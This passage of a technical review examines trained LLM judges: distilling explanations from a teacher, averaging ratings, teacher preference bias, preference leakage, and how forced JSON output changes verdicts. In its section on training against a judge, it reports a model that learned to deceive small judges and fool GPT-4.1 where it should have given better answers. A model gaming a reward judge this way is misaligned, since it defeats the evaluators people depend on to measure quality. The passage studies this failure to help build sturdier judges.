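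Two of the baselines, GenRM and GenRM-CoT, follow designs from *Generative Verifiers* (2024). GenRM learns to output the human rating with no explanation. GenRM-CoT learns to reproduce a brief comment from the teacher followed by the rating, as one text. Exp-Eval-SFT has an explainer that only imitates the teacher, while Exp-Eval-RLHF adds the reward step. The table shows Spearman's rho and then Kendall's tau with the human ratings.

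| Judge | Summaries | Safety | Books | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.439 / 0.374 | 0.642 / 0.557 | 0.199 / 0.154 | – |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B, prompted | 0.336 / 0.289 | 0.313 / 0.274 | 0.239 / 0.195 | 0.257 / 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.464 / 0.399 | 0.638 / 0.522 | 0.205 / 0.165 | 0.261 / 0.184 |
| GenRM | 0.246 / 0.232 | 0.672 / 0.592 | 0.286 / 0.255 | 0.199 / 0.136 |
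| GenRM-CoT | 0.358 / 0.300 | 0.641 / 0.511 | 0.139 / 0.108 | 0.266 / 0.179 |
| Exp-Eval-SFT | 0.464 / 0.426 | 0.665 / 0.561 | 0.251 / 0.217 | 0.287 / 0.195 |
| Exp-Eval-RLHF | 0.480 / 0.434 | 0.709 / 0.607 | 0.346 / 0.288 | 0.315 / 0.213 |

Exp-Eval-RLHF has the highest correlation on every task. The next table gives 95% bootstrap intervals for its lead in rho over each baseline.

| Lead over | Summaries | Safety | Books | Images |
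|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.007 to 0.059 | 0.054 to 0.079 | 0.103 to 0.191 | – |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 0.111 to 0.168 | 0.371 to 0.417 | 0.071 to 0.144 | −0.006 to 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.008 to 0.044 | 0.051 to 0.080 | 0.098 to 0.177 | −0.011 to 0.129 |
| GenRM | 0.206 to 0.278 | 0.026 to 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.091 | 0.046 to 0.186 |
| GenRM-CoT | 0.098 to 0.148 | 0.057 to 0.080 | 0.160 to 0.248 | −0.009 to 0.108 |

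On summaries, the student probably beat its teacher, but the interval for its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes zero. On images, three of the four intervals include zero.

The intervals for tau lead to the same conclusions with one exception. On summaries, the interval for the student's lead over Claude is 0.013 to 0.061, which excludes zero. Ties may explain this lead. The rater learned from whole-number ratings, while the prompted judges could give any number from 0 to 1, so the student's scores are probably coarser, and the common version of tau, tau-b, tends to favor coarse scores. Treating the student and Claude as equal on this task would be safer.

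The prompted judges did slightly worse on the book task when Ghari and colleagues added a few human-rated examples to the prompt.

### Imitation alone lost to labels alone on two tasks

On safety and books, Exp-Eval-SFT, which learned to imitate the teacher's explanations, scored lower than GenRM, which learned from human ratings alone. The scores were 0.665 against 0.672 on safety and 0.251 against 0.286 on books. The reward step raised the student to 0.709 on safety and 0.346 on books, and the intervals for its lead over GenRM exclude zero.

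The single-model baselines show the same split. Writing a comment first raised the correlation from 0.246 to 0.358 on summaries and from 0.199 to 0.266 on images, but lowered it from 0.672 to 0.641 on safety and from 0.286 to 0.139 on books.

The teacher's ability would explain this pattern. On summaries and images, the prompted teacher agreed with people more than GenRM did, and so did both students trained to imitate its explanations. All three did worse than GenRM on safety and books. An explanation conveys the teacher's view of an answer, which is less helpful if the student could learn a better one from the labels. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but before paying for thousands of explanations, a developer could cheaply compare a label-only student with a prompted teacher on the same few hundred human ratings.

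Summarization was also the only task where the training texts (Reddit posts) and test texts (news) came from different sources. GenRM may have learned patterns that worked on Reddit posts but failed on news, while the teacher's comments on accuracy apply equally well to both.

Exp-Eval-SFT beat GenRM-CoT on all four tasks, although both learned from the teacher's writing and human ratings. One would expect this if a long explanation dilutes the training signal from the rating. However, richer explanations could account for some of the difference, because Exp-Eval-SFT's explainer learned comments and scores for each dimension, while GenRM-CoT learned only brief comments.

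The reward step added 0.016 to rho on summaries, 0.044 on safety, 0.095 on books and 0.028 on images. Ghari and colleagues don't give intervals for these gains. Judging by the intervals for similar comparisons, the gains on safety and books are probably real, and the gain on summaries could be due to chance.

Better explanations may not be the whole reason for the gains. The paper doesn't say whether Exp-Eval-SFT also got a rater retrained on its explainer's texts. If it didn't, retraining the rater may explain some of the gains. The study also has no version of GenRM-CoT trained with the same reward for making the human rating probable, so the results are better evidence for using human ratings to reward explanations than for splitting the judge in two.

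### Averaging eight ratings

The trained judges that write explanations (GenRM-CoT and both versions of Exp-Eval) produced eight explanations for each test item, and Ghari and colleagues averaged the eight resulting ratings. They don't report doing the same for the prompted judges, and the example prompt specifies a single score. If the prompted judges gave only one rating per item, part of the student's lead comes from averaging.

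Averaging a judge's repeated scores can make it much more accurate. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used prompted judges to score each answer eight times on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best of four answers. Averaging the scores raised accuracy by 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for its mini version and 19.1 for the nano version. But their test counted a tie for first place as wrong, and averaging cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, so some of the gain came from breaking ties.

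*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most likely verdict with the probability-weighted average of all its possible verdicts. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, again partly because it produced fewer ties. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measured correlation with human ratings, as Ghari and colleagues did, and found only modest gains from averaging several runs of a judge.

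A standard formula shows how much averaging would have to help. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging $k$ runs raises the correlation with people from $c$ to

$$c\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)s}},$$

where $s$ is the correlation between two runs of the same judge. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks.) With eight runs, Claude's 0.464 on summaries would reach the student's 0.480 if $s$ were about 0.92. The teacher's 0.439 would get there if $s$ were about 0.81. Some judges repeat themselves more closely than that, in which case averaging would add very little. On books, the best prompted judge would catch up only if two of its runs had a correlation of 0.40, which seems unlikely.

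Averaging could bring Claude level with the student on summaries, or slightly ahead, but it is unlikely to explain the results on books. Running the prompted judges eight times on the same test items would show how much averaging helps them.

GenRM may also be weaker in the Apple study than it needs to be. The original version in *Generative Verifiers* uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as a graded score, while the Apple study's version outputs a rating directly. Averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would take almost no extra compute and could reduce Exp-Eval's lead of 0.036 on safety.

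Averaging also offsets much of the computation saved by using a small model. The student has about one thirteenth as many parameters as its teacher, but it writes eight explanations and eight ratings for each answer. Ghari and colleagues describe the student as more efficient but don't report running times or costs.

### The attackers rated their own success

Ghari and colleagues write that human annotators rated how successful each attack on the AI assistant was. The ratings come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study in which 324 paid workers tried to make an assistant behave badly. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4, so the student's 0.709 measures how well it predicts the attackers' ratings of their own success.

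Other people often rated the attacks differently from the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters. Merging the five rating levels into two, success and failure, raised it to 0.49.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Ghari and colleagues used 70% of the conversations for training and 20% for testing, and they don't mention keeping each worker's conversations in the same set. If they split the data at random, most attackers in the test set were also in the training set. Some workers reused a template, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. A trained judge could learn how attackers usually rated a template without assessing the assistant's reply.

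A prompted judge has no such opportunity, so this could inflate the student's lead over Claude and GPT-OSS-120B. It might also help explain why GenRM did so well on safety. It matters less for Exp-Eval's lead over GenRM, because both had the same training data. Putting each attacker's conversations entirely in either the training set or the test set would show how large the effect is.

The labels may also not suit the purpose. Workers were told to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", so a worker could count a crude joke as a successful attack. A company that wants to block dangerous instructions would need ratings of how dangerous the replies are.

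### Smaller students and help from the teacher

The 9-billion-parameter student did best on summaries, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3-4B did nearly as well. The smallest student, Gemma-2-2B, did very badly. Ghari and colleagues also combined each student with the teacher in an ensemble that kept learning during use.

| Student | Rho alone | Rho with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.143 | 0.438 |
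| Qwen-3-4B | 0.436 | 0.477 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.480 | 0.486 |

The teacher alone scored 0.439. Size alone may not explain the collapse at 2 billion parameters, because the 4-billion-parameter student belongs to a different model family. Ghari and colleagues report the 2-billion-parameter student's results only for summaries. That student may have failed to learn the task at all, or may have learned to judge Reddit summaries but not news summaries. A method's success at 9 billion parameters doesn't guarantee that it will work at 2 billion.

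The ensemble's rating is a weighted sum of the two judges' ratings,

$$\hat r = \omega_a \hat r_a + \omega_m \hat r_m,$$

where $\hat r_a$ comes from the teacher and $\hat r_m$ from the student. A person rates a small share of the items, and the algorithm uses these ratings to adjust the weights. It also keeps track of whether the ensemble has been more accurate than the student alone, and calls the teacher more often if it has.

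For the 2-billion-parameter student, the ensemble did no better than the teacher alone. The 4-billion-parameter student benefited most from the ensemble, which was about 0.04 better than either judge alone. This suggests that the student and teacher made different mistakes. But Kendall's tau fell slightly, from 0.389 to 0.383, perhaps because mixing in the teacher's finer scores broke up ties. The largest student barely improved.

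On images, the ensemble raised rho from 0.315 to 0.336. Its lead over the teacher was 0.047 to 0.111, while the student's own lead was too uncertain to rule out zero. The ensemble needed human ratings for 10% of the test images (about 100) and a teacher rating for every image, so it costs more than using the teacher alone.

A second theorem establishes that the algorithm has sublinear regret. Over $T$ items, its total error exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by an amount that grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The average excess error per item therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, provided that the learning rate and exploration setting are smaller for larger $T$.

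The experiments used fixed settings of 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, with human ratings for 10% of items, the published bound on average excess error is at least 1.2 per item. The theorem already assumes that no error exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A tighter version would apply to the image test, where the teacher rated every item. The measured gains are a better reason to use the ensemble than the bound is.

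### RewardBench 2

Ghari and colleagues tested whether Exp-Eval works beyond its training tasks by running it on RewardBench 2. They used a larger base model, Qwen3-14B, and added the human feedback in HelpSteer3 to the training data. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In five of them, the judge must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth has questions with several correct answers.

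Exp-Eval scored 76.6 overall, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 75.3 and 76.7 for two reward models with 27 billion parameters. It did better than all three at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter, but still scored only 50.6 on that task.

Small models that produce only a score had already done better on this test. Malik and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5 for another version of it. A judge therefore doesn't need written explanations to do well on the test. The study doesn't include a Qwen3-14B judge trained on the same ratings without explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations helped.

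RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a judge can find errors, not whether it shares people's preferences. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. Malik and colleagues tested whether judges notice answers that stray from the question by having a model rewrite the prompts slightly, so that its answers would miss the point of the original. A good score suggests that Exp-Eval learned something general, but it can't replace a comparison with human ratings on a user's particular task.

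### Whether the explanations are useful

Training an explainer to help a rater could make its explanations less useful to people. To check, Ghari and colleagues had Qwen-3-VL-32B accept or reject one explanation for each test item. An acceptable explanation had to identify relevant evidence, connect it to the task, give enough detail and be specific to the item. Qwen-3-VL-32B also assessed explanations in which the team had replaced the comments on one or two criteria with generic text.

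| Explanations accepted | Summaries | Safety | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp-Eval-SFT | 97.7% | 83.7% | 99.9% |
| Exp-Eval-RLHF | 98.2% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| Exp-Eval-RLHF with generic comments | 68.0% | 33.8% | 84.6% |

The reward step didn't make the explanations noticeably vaguer. The judge accepted the damaged explanations less often, which shows that it can detect generic text, but it still accepted most of them for summaries and books. It may have been right to accept some of these, because their remaining comments were intact.

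The test shows much less about whether the explanations are true. The judge's instructions call for specific and relevant evidence but include nothing about rejecting false statements. A false comment that Summary B gives the wrong length for the closure would still be specific and relevant, and it could earn a high reward during training if it made the human rating more probable.

Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the judge's decisions. They describe the explanations mainly as help for the rater, and the correlations are the right way to test whether they do help. If people are going to read the explanations, a better test would be to plant errors, as in Li and colleagues' study, and check whether the explainer names them both before and after the reward step.

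## What the student inherits from its teacher

A student can copy its teacher's mistakes, copy its teacher's preferences, or make new errors because it is too small for the task. Suppose the teacher rarely checks numbers and gives Summary B of the bridge story full marks for accuracy. A student trained on thousands of such explanations copies the mistake. It learns to skip the numbers too, so it misses the wrong vote count. If the teacher instead notices the wrong count but still picks Summary B because it favors longer summaries, the student learns that preference. A student that is too small for the task can learn from sound explanations to compare the vote counts, but still misread the article and write that the vote really was unanimous.

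*CHSM8* (2026), a chess project, trained a 1-billion-parameter student to label games the way a 31-billion-parameter teacher did, and the student copied the teacher's mistakes. Known facts about the games contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's. A version the developers call "clean" lowered the rate to 0.5%, so mistakes that a program can check don't have to be permanent.

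A judge's preferences are harder to identify because people may share them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. Some may have deserved to win, since a longer summary can cover more. *PRIMEAPE* offers a better test, with pairs that people called a tie. When a judge picked a winner anyway, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. But judges differed a lot. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less than people did.

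Small judges can make errors as basic as failing to finish their output. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model's reasoning and scores. After supervised fine-tuning, 5–10% of the outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%, so the errors came at least partly from the training, not just from the models' size.

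Comparing how the student, the teacher and people judge the same summaries helps to separate inherited errors from new ones. An error is probably inherited if the student and teacher both disagree with people, and probably new if only the student does. To tell a stylistic preference from a mistake, a researcher can rewrite a summary in a different style without changing its content. If the verdict changes, style is affecting it.

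### Teacher preference bias

A student can learn to prefer its teacher's writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias. A judge has it if it picks the teacher's answers much more often than those answers are actually better.

One copy of Mistral-7B was trained on verdicts and explanations from GPT-4, and another on verdicts and explanations from GPT-3.5-Turbo for the same pairs of answers. Both then judged MT-Bench comparisons in which GPT-4 had written one of the two answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time. The copy trained on GPT-4's verdicts picked it 75.3% of the time, and the copy trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's picked it 66.5%.

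A harder test used a subset of OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the bad answer in each pair and another model had written the good one. The student of GPT-4 was right on only 18.2% of these pairs, compared with 26.9% for the student of GPT-3.5. But Mistral-7B was right on only 32.2% before this training, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the low accuracy therefore comes from small judges preferring polished bad answers, whichever model taught them. The gap between the two students is better evidence of teacher preference bias than either score alone.

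A teacher's explanations alone can pass on its bias. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only training pairs on which both teachers gave the same verdict, so that only the explanations differed. GPT-4's student still did worse, with 18.0% against 23.0% for the other student. In one example, GPT-4's explanation praised depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that biased verdicts also contribute, because the gap was smaller than before, but it shrank on only one of their two training sets. On the other, it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

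Their remedy adds an assistant model, a cheaper model that doesn't share the teacher's preference for its own answers. They tried GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B in this role. The method has three stages:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. A separate model trains with DPO on 1,000 pairs where the two agree, and the developers then use it to check every label.
2. The assistant lists the severe flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to take them into account. If the teacher had praised Summary B's rich detail, the new explanation should also mention the wrong vote count.
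3. The student trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten explanations.

The check in the first stage uses the margin

$$t = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is the question, $r^+$ is the answer with the better label, $r^-$ is the other answer, $\pi$ is the separate model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its reference model. A large margin means that training on the agreed pairs made $r^+$ more likely relative to $r^-$. The developers keep a pair only if its margin is above a threshold, which they set at 5.

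| Judge | GPT-4's answer chosen (MT-Bench) | Accuracy on OffsetBias subset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.8% | – |
| Student of GPT-4 | 75.3% | 18.2% |
| With GPT-3.5-Turbo as assistant | 68.7% | 39.1% |
| With Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 69.4% | 37.3% |

The remedy removed about half of the excess preference for GPT-4's answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as assistant, filtering the labels alone raised accuracy on OffsetBias to 27.4%, and rewriting the explanations alone raised it to 33.5%. The full method's accuracy fell to 27.7% when the threshold was set to 0 instead of 5, and to 23.9% when it was set to 10, so anyone using the method on other data would need to tune the threshold.

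Even the best version did worse than guessing on OffsetBias. On the two ordinary benchmarks with human labels, using GPT-3.5-Turbo raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on each, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 test pairs. The method seems worth using if the judge will often compare the teacher's answers with those of other models. Choosing a different teacher is simpler, and the student of GPT-3.5 was closer to people's preference rate on MT-Bench than either corrected judge, though slightly less accurate overall.

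### Preference leakage

A related problem arises when the judge and the system it judges derive from the same model. Suppose a company trains its summarizer on text from GPT-4o and then has GPT-4o judge the summaries. The summarizer may get a high score partly because it writes in a style that GPT-4o rates highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

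They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. Two of the small models answered the same test questions, and the two large models that had taught them judged which answers were better. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score is

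$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right), \qquad A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}.$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges give the same win rates, the score is zero.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Every high score involved Gemini, which may mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The score only detects differences between two judges, so it misses any preference they share. It also uses no human labels, so it can't show which judge agrees less with people.

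Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A small model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was therefore almost as strong after an extra generation of training. The study used only large general models as judges. A small judge distilled from GPT-4o could plausibly favor a summarizer that also learned from GPT-4o, but the study didn't test this.

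Much of the leakage seems to come from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The smallest students had the highest leakage scores, perhaps because they learned their teacher's formatting more easily than its knowledge. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small text classifier identified a student's teacher with 82.4% accuracy.

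Li and colleagues also used human labels to test ways of reducing GPT-4's bias when judging its students. Changing the prompt didn't help. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. A score of zero means GPT-4 wrongly picks and wrongly rejects its students equally often. Anyone using a small judge should at least find out which model taught it and avoid using it to compare that model's students with other systems.

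### Agreement with the teacher and agreement with people

A student that copies its teacher's mistakes and preferences will agree with the teacher more often, so high agreement can be misleading. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, trained Llama-3-8B to imitate GPT-4o as a judge. The student reads a model's reasoning about an exam question and a list of facts needed to answer it, then decides whether the reasoning used each fact correctly, used it incorrectly or left it out.

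The student's F1 scores were 96.3 and 94.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. In the paper's appendix, 96.3 is the score for whether the reasoning used a fact and 94.7 is the score for whether it used the fact correctly, but the main text reverses the two.

More importantly, also according to the appendix, both scores use GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers. They show that the student copies GPT-4o very well on new exam questions, but not that either model is right. The study's only human check was on a different task, in which GPT-4o used web search to verify the listed facts. It rejected 232 of them, but when Hwang and colleagues reviewed 100 of these by hand, they found that only 33 were false. GPT-4o might be much better at judging the reasoning, but finding out would require comparing its labels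 with people's.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge, trained to find serious failures in how-to instructions, with both its teacher, GPT-5, and human annotators. The judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of annotators 80.5% of the time, so measuring only its agreement with GPT-5 would have overstated its agreement with people by 10 points. Five frontier models agreed with people 76.5–83.0% of the time on the same 200 examples, so the student is a good judge by that standard.

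A student that also trains on human labels can agree less with its teacher and more with people than one that trains only on the teacher's verdicts. Suppose a teacher agrees with people on 70 of 100 pairs of summaries, and 20 of its 30 errors come from picking a longer summary despite a factual error. A student trained only on the teacher's verdicts copies all 30 errors and adds 5 of its own, so it agrees with the teacher on 95 pairs and with people on 65. A second student also trains on human labels and learns that a factual error matters more than length. It makes the same 5 new errors but corrects 15 of the 20 length errors, so it agrees with the teacher on 80 pairs and with people on 80.

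| Judge | Agreement with teacher | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 70% |
| Student trained on the teacher's verdicts | 95% | 65% |
| Student also trained on human labels | 80% | 80% |

Human labels help here mainly because the teacher's errors follow a pattern that a student can learn to correct. Exp-Eval's student, which was trained on human ratings, beat its teacher on news summaries.

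Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on which version of the teacher it is compared with. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its judges, which learned from GPT-4, surpassed it on PandaLM, a test set with human labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) lists GPT-4's agreement with people on that set as 66.5%. But *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) measured 75.8% for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 68.2% for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM.

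### Whether trained judges work on new tasks

Huang and colleagues tested four early judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare pairs of answers, Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both. The table shows accuracy on the two pairwise tests and correlation on the scoring test. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests.

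| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus compared pairs of answers more accurately when it scored each answer separately, but it still reached only 54.2% and 45.3%. New instructions also had little effect on the judges. Auto-J was right about errors in summaries 53.1% of the time when prompted specifically about them, and 53.5% with its usual prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format when the researchers instructed them to reason before giving a verdict.

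Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about one twentieth their size that picks a label instead of writing text, on the same data. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, compared with 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter judge that wrote its output, and nearly matched that judge on the PandaLM test. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the examples were too long for it. The experiment shows that a model can score well on familiar data without a general ability to judge, but not that training always destroys that ability.

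Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, got much better results with more varied training data. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks, including pairwise choices, single scores and written explanations. On 8 of 12 benchmarks, versions of this judge beat all the popular proprietary judges tested. Eleven of the 12 benchmarks were absent from training. The early judges' narrow training data therefore seems a more likely cause of their failures than fine-tuning itself, although this judge was also larger.

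Training a judge on varied subjects may not prepare it for a new format if every example has the same format. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on six image tasks that all asked for a yes-or-no verdict on one image, then asked them to choose the safer of two images. The untrained model scored 73.1, the judge trained by SFT scored 49.4, and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 82.2. Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with teaching the judge the underlying criteria. But that judge also learned to reason before its verdict, while the SFT judge trained only on labels, so the reasoning may explain part of the difference.

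A judge can also become outdated while its task stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, and every judge did worse on math answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, so the old training data was part of the problem, though the newer answers may also have been harder to judge. The retrained judges still handled older answers about as well as before. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models as the training answers.

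A judge of news summaries is safest when it is trained on several kinds of articles and output formats and retested against human labels whenever the summarizer changes.

### Training another model against the judge

A judge's errors matter more when its scores are used as a reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then trained other models to get high scores from those judges. When the judges gave only a score, the models' scores from the judges kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but the researchers found that the best-scoring model had learned to deceive the judges instead of giving better answers. Its outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The small judges' close agreement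 with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers had not revealed this weakness.

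## What forced JSON output does to a verdict

A program usually has to read the judge's verdict, so developers often require the judge to answer in JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field. Some researchers have found that this makes models less accurate, and others that it does no harm. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up four different changes:

- The prompt asks for JSON, so the judge has to get the format right as well as the verdict.
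- Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it.
- The order of the fields puts the verdict before or after the explanation.
- A schema (the list of permitted fields and values) that has only a verdict field leaves no room for reasoning.

### How constrained decoding can change a verdict

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

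$$p_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_t} p(s \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of tokens the format allows at step $t$, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a judge is comparing the two summaries of the bridge story, and the schema accepts only "A" or "B" as the verdict. The judge has written the field name and an opening quotation mark, and its next token has these probabilities:

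| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the mask, the judge would most likely write "Summary". Suppose it would then write "A" nine times out of ten, which makes its total probability of choosing Summary A about 0.60. The mask blocks "Summary", so B becomes the most likely verdict. The judge's assessment of the summaries is the same, but it tends to express one verdict in words that the schema doesn't accept. Listing the permitted values in the prompt should make this rarer, as should a schema that accepts "Summary A" and "Summary B".

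Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer, $R$ is the reasoning that the model has already written, and the format permits $Y^*$, then

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^* \mid x, R),$$

because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. In the example, $Z_t$ is 0.40, so the probability of the exact answer "A" rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

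The theorem counts this as an improvement even if Summary A is the better summary, because it treats the words "Summary A" as a wrong answer. For anyone who would have accepted those words, the probability of the right verdict falls from about 0.60 to 0.25. The theorem also assumes that the reasoning stays the same. A mask that covers the judge's comments as well as its verdict can change those comments, and Nguyen and colleagues show that masking could then improve or worsen the verdict.

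### Where the verdict goes

Here are two schemas for judging the summaries, with descriptions in place of the values. The first puts the verdict at the top:

```
{
  "verdict": "A or B",
  "accuracy": "comment on both summaries",
  "coherence": "comment on both summaries",
  "coverage": "comment on both summaries"
}
```

The second puts it at the bottom:

```
{
  "accuracy": "comment on both summaries",
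  "coherence": "comment on both summaries",
  "coverage": "comment on both summaries",
  "verdict": "A or B"
}
```

A program looks up JSON fields by name, so it gets the same information whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation. But putting the verdict first makes the judge choose before it has written that Summary B calls the vote unanimous.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave 30 judge models the same instructions, with the verdict and explanation fields in either order, and compared the verdicts with a human annotator's labels. Putting the verdict first gave slightly worse results on average, and the difference was larger for small models. The explanations were limited to 50 words, so even a short one seems to help if it comes before the verdict.

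A schema with only a verdict field has the same problem and also removes the explanation. How much this matters depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reasoning before the score made little difference for GPT-4o when its instructions described what each score meant.

A judge told to give its reasoning before its verdict may still put the verdict first, so developers should check the order in its raw output. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an early "JSON mode" that guaranteed valid JSON. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response. It therefore answered without reasoning first, which could by itself explain much of its poor score.

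### The dispute that began in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* drew wide attention to the idea that asking a model for JSON may make its answers less accurate. In it, Tam and colleagues tested five models, all now several generations old, on reasoning and classification tasks. The table shows how accurately four of them answered grade-school math questions when the prompt asked for plain text, JSON of any kind, or JSON with particular fields. The last column gives the share of JSON outputs on these questions that a program couldn't read.

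| Model | Plain text | Any JSON | JSON with set fields | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
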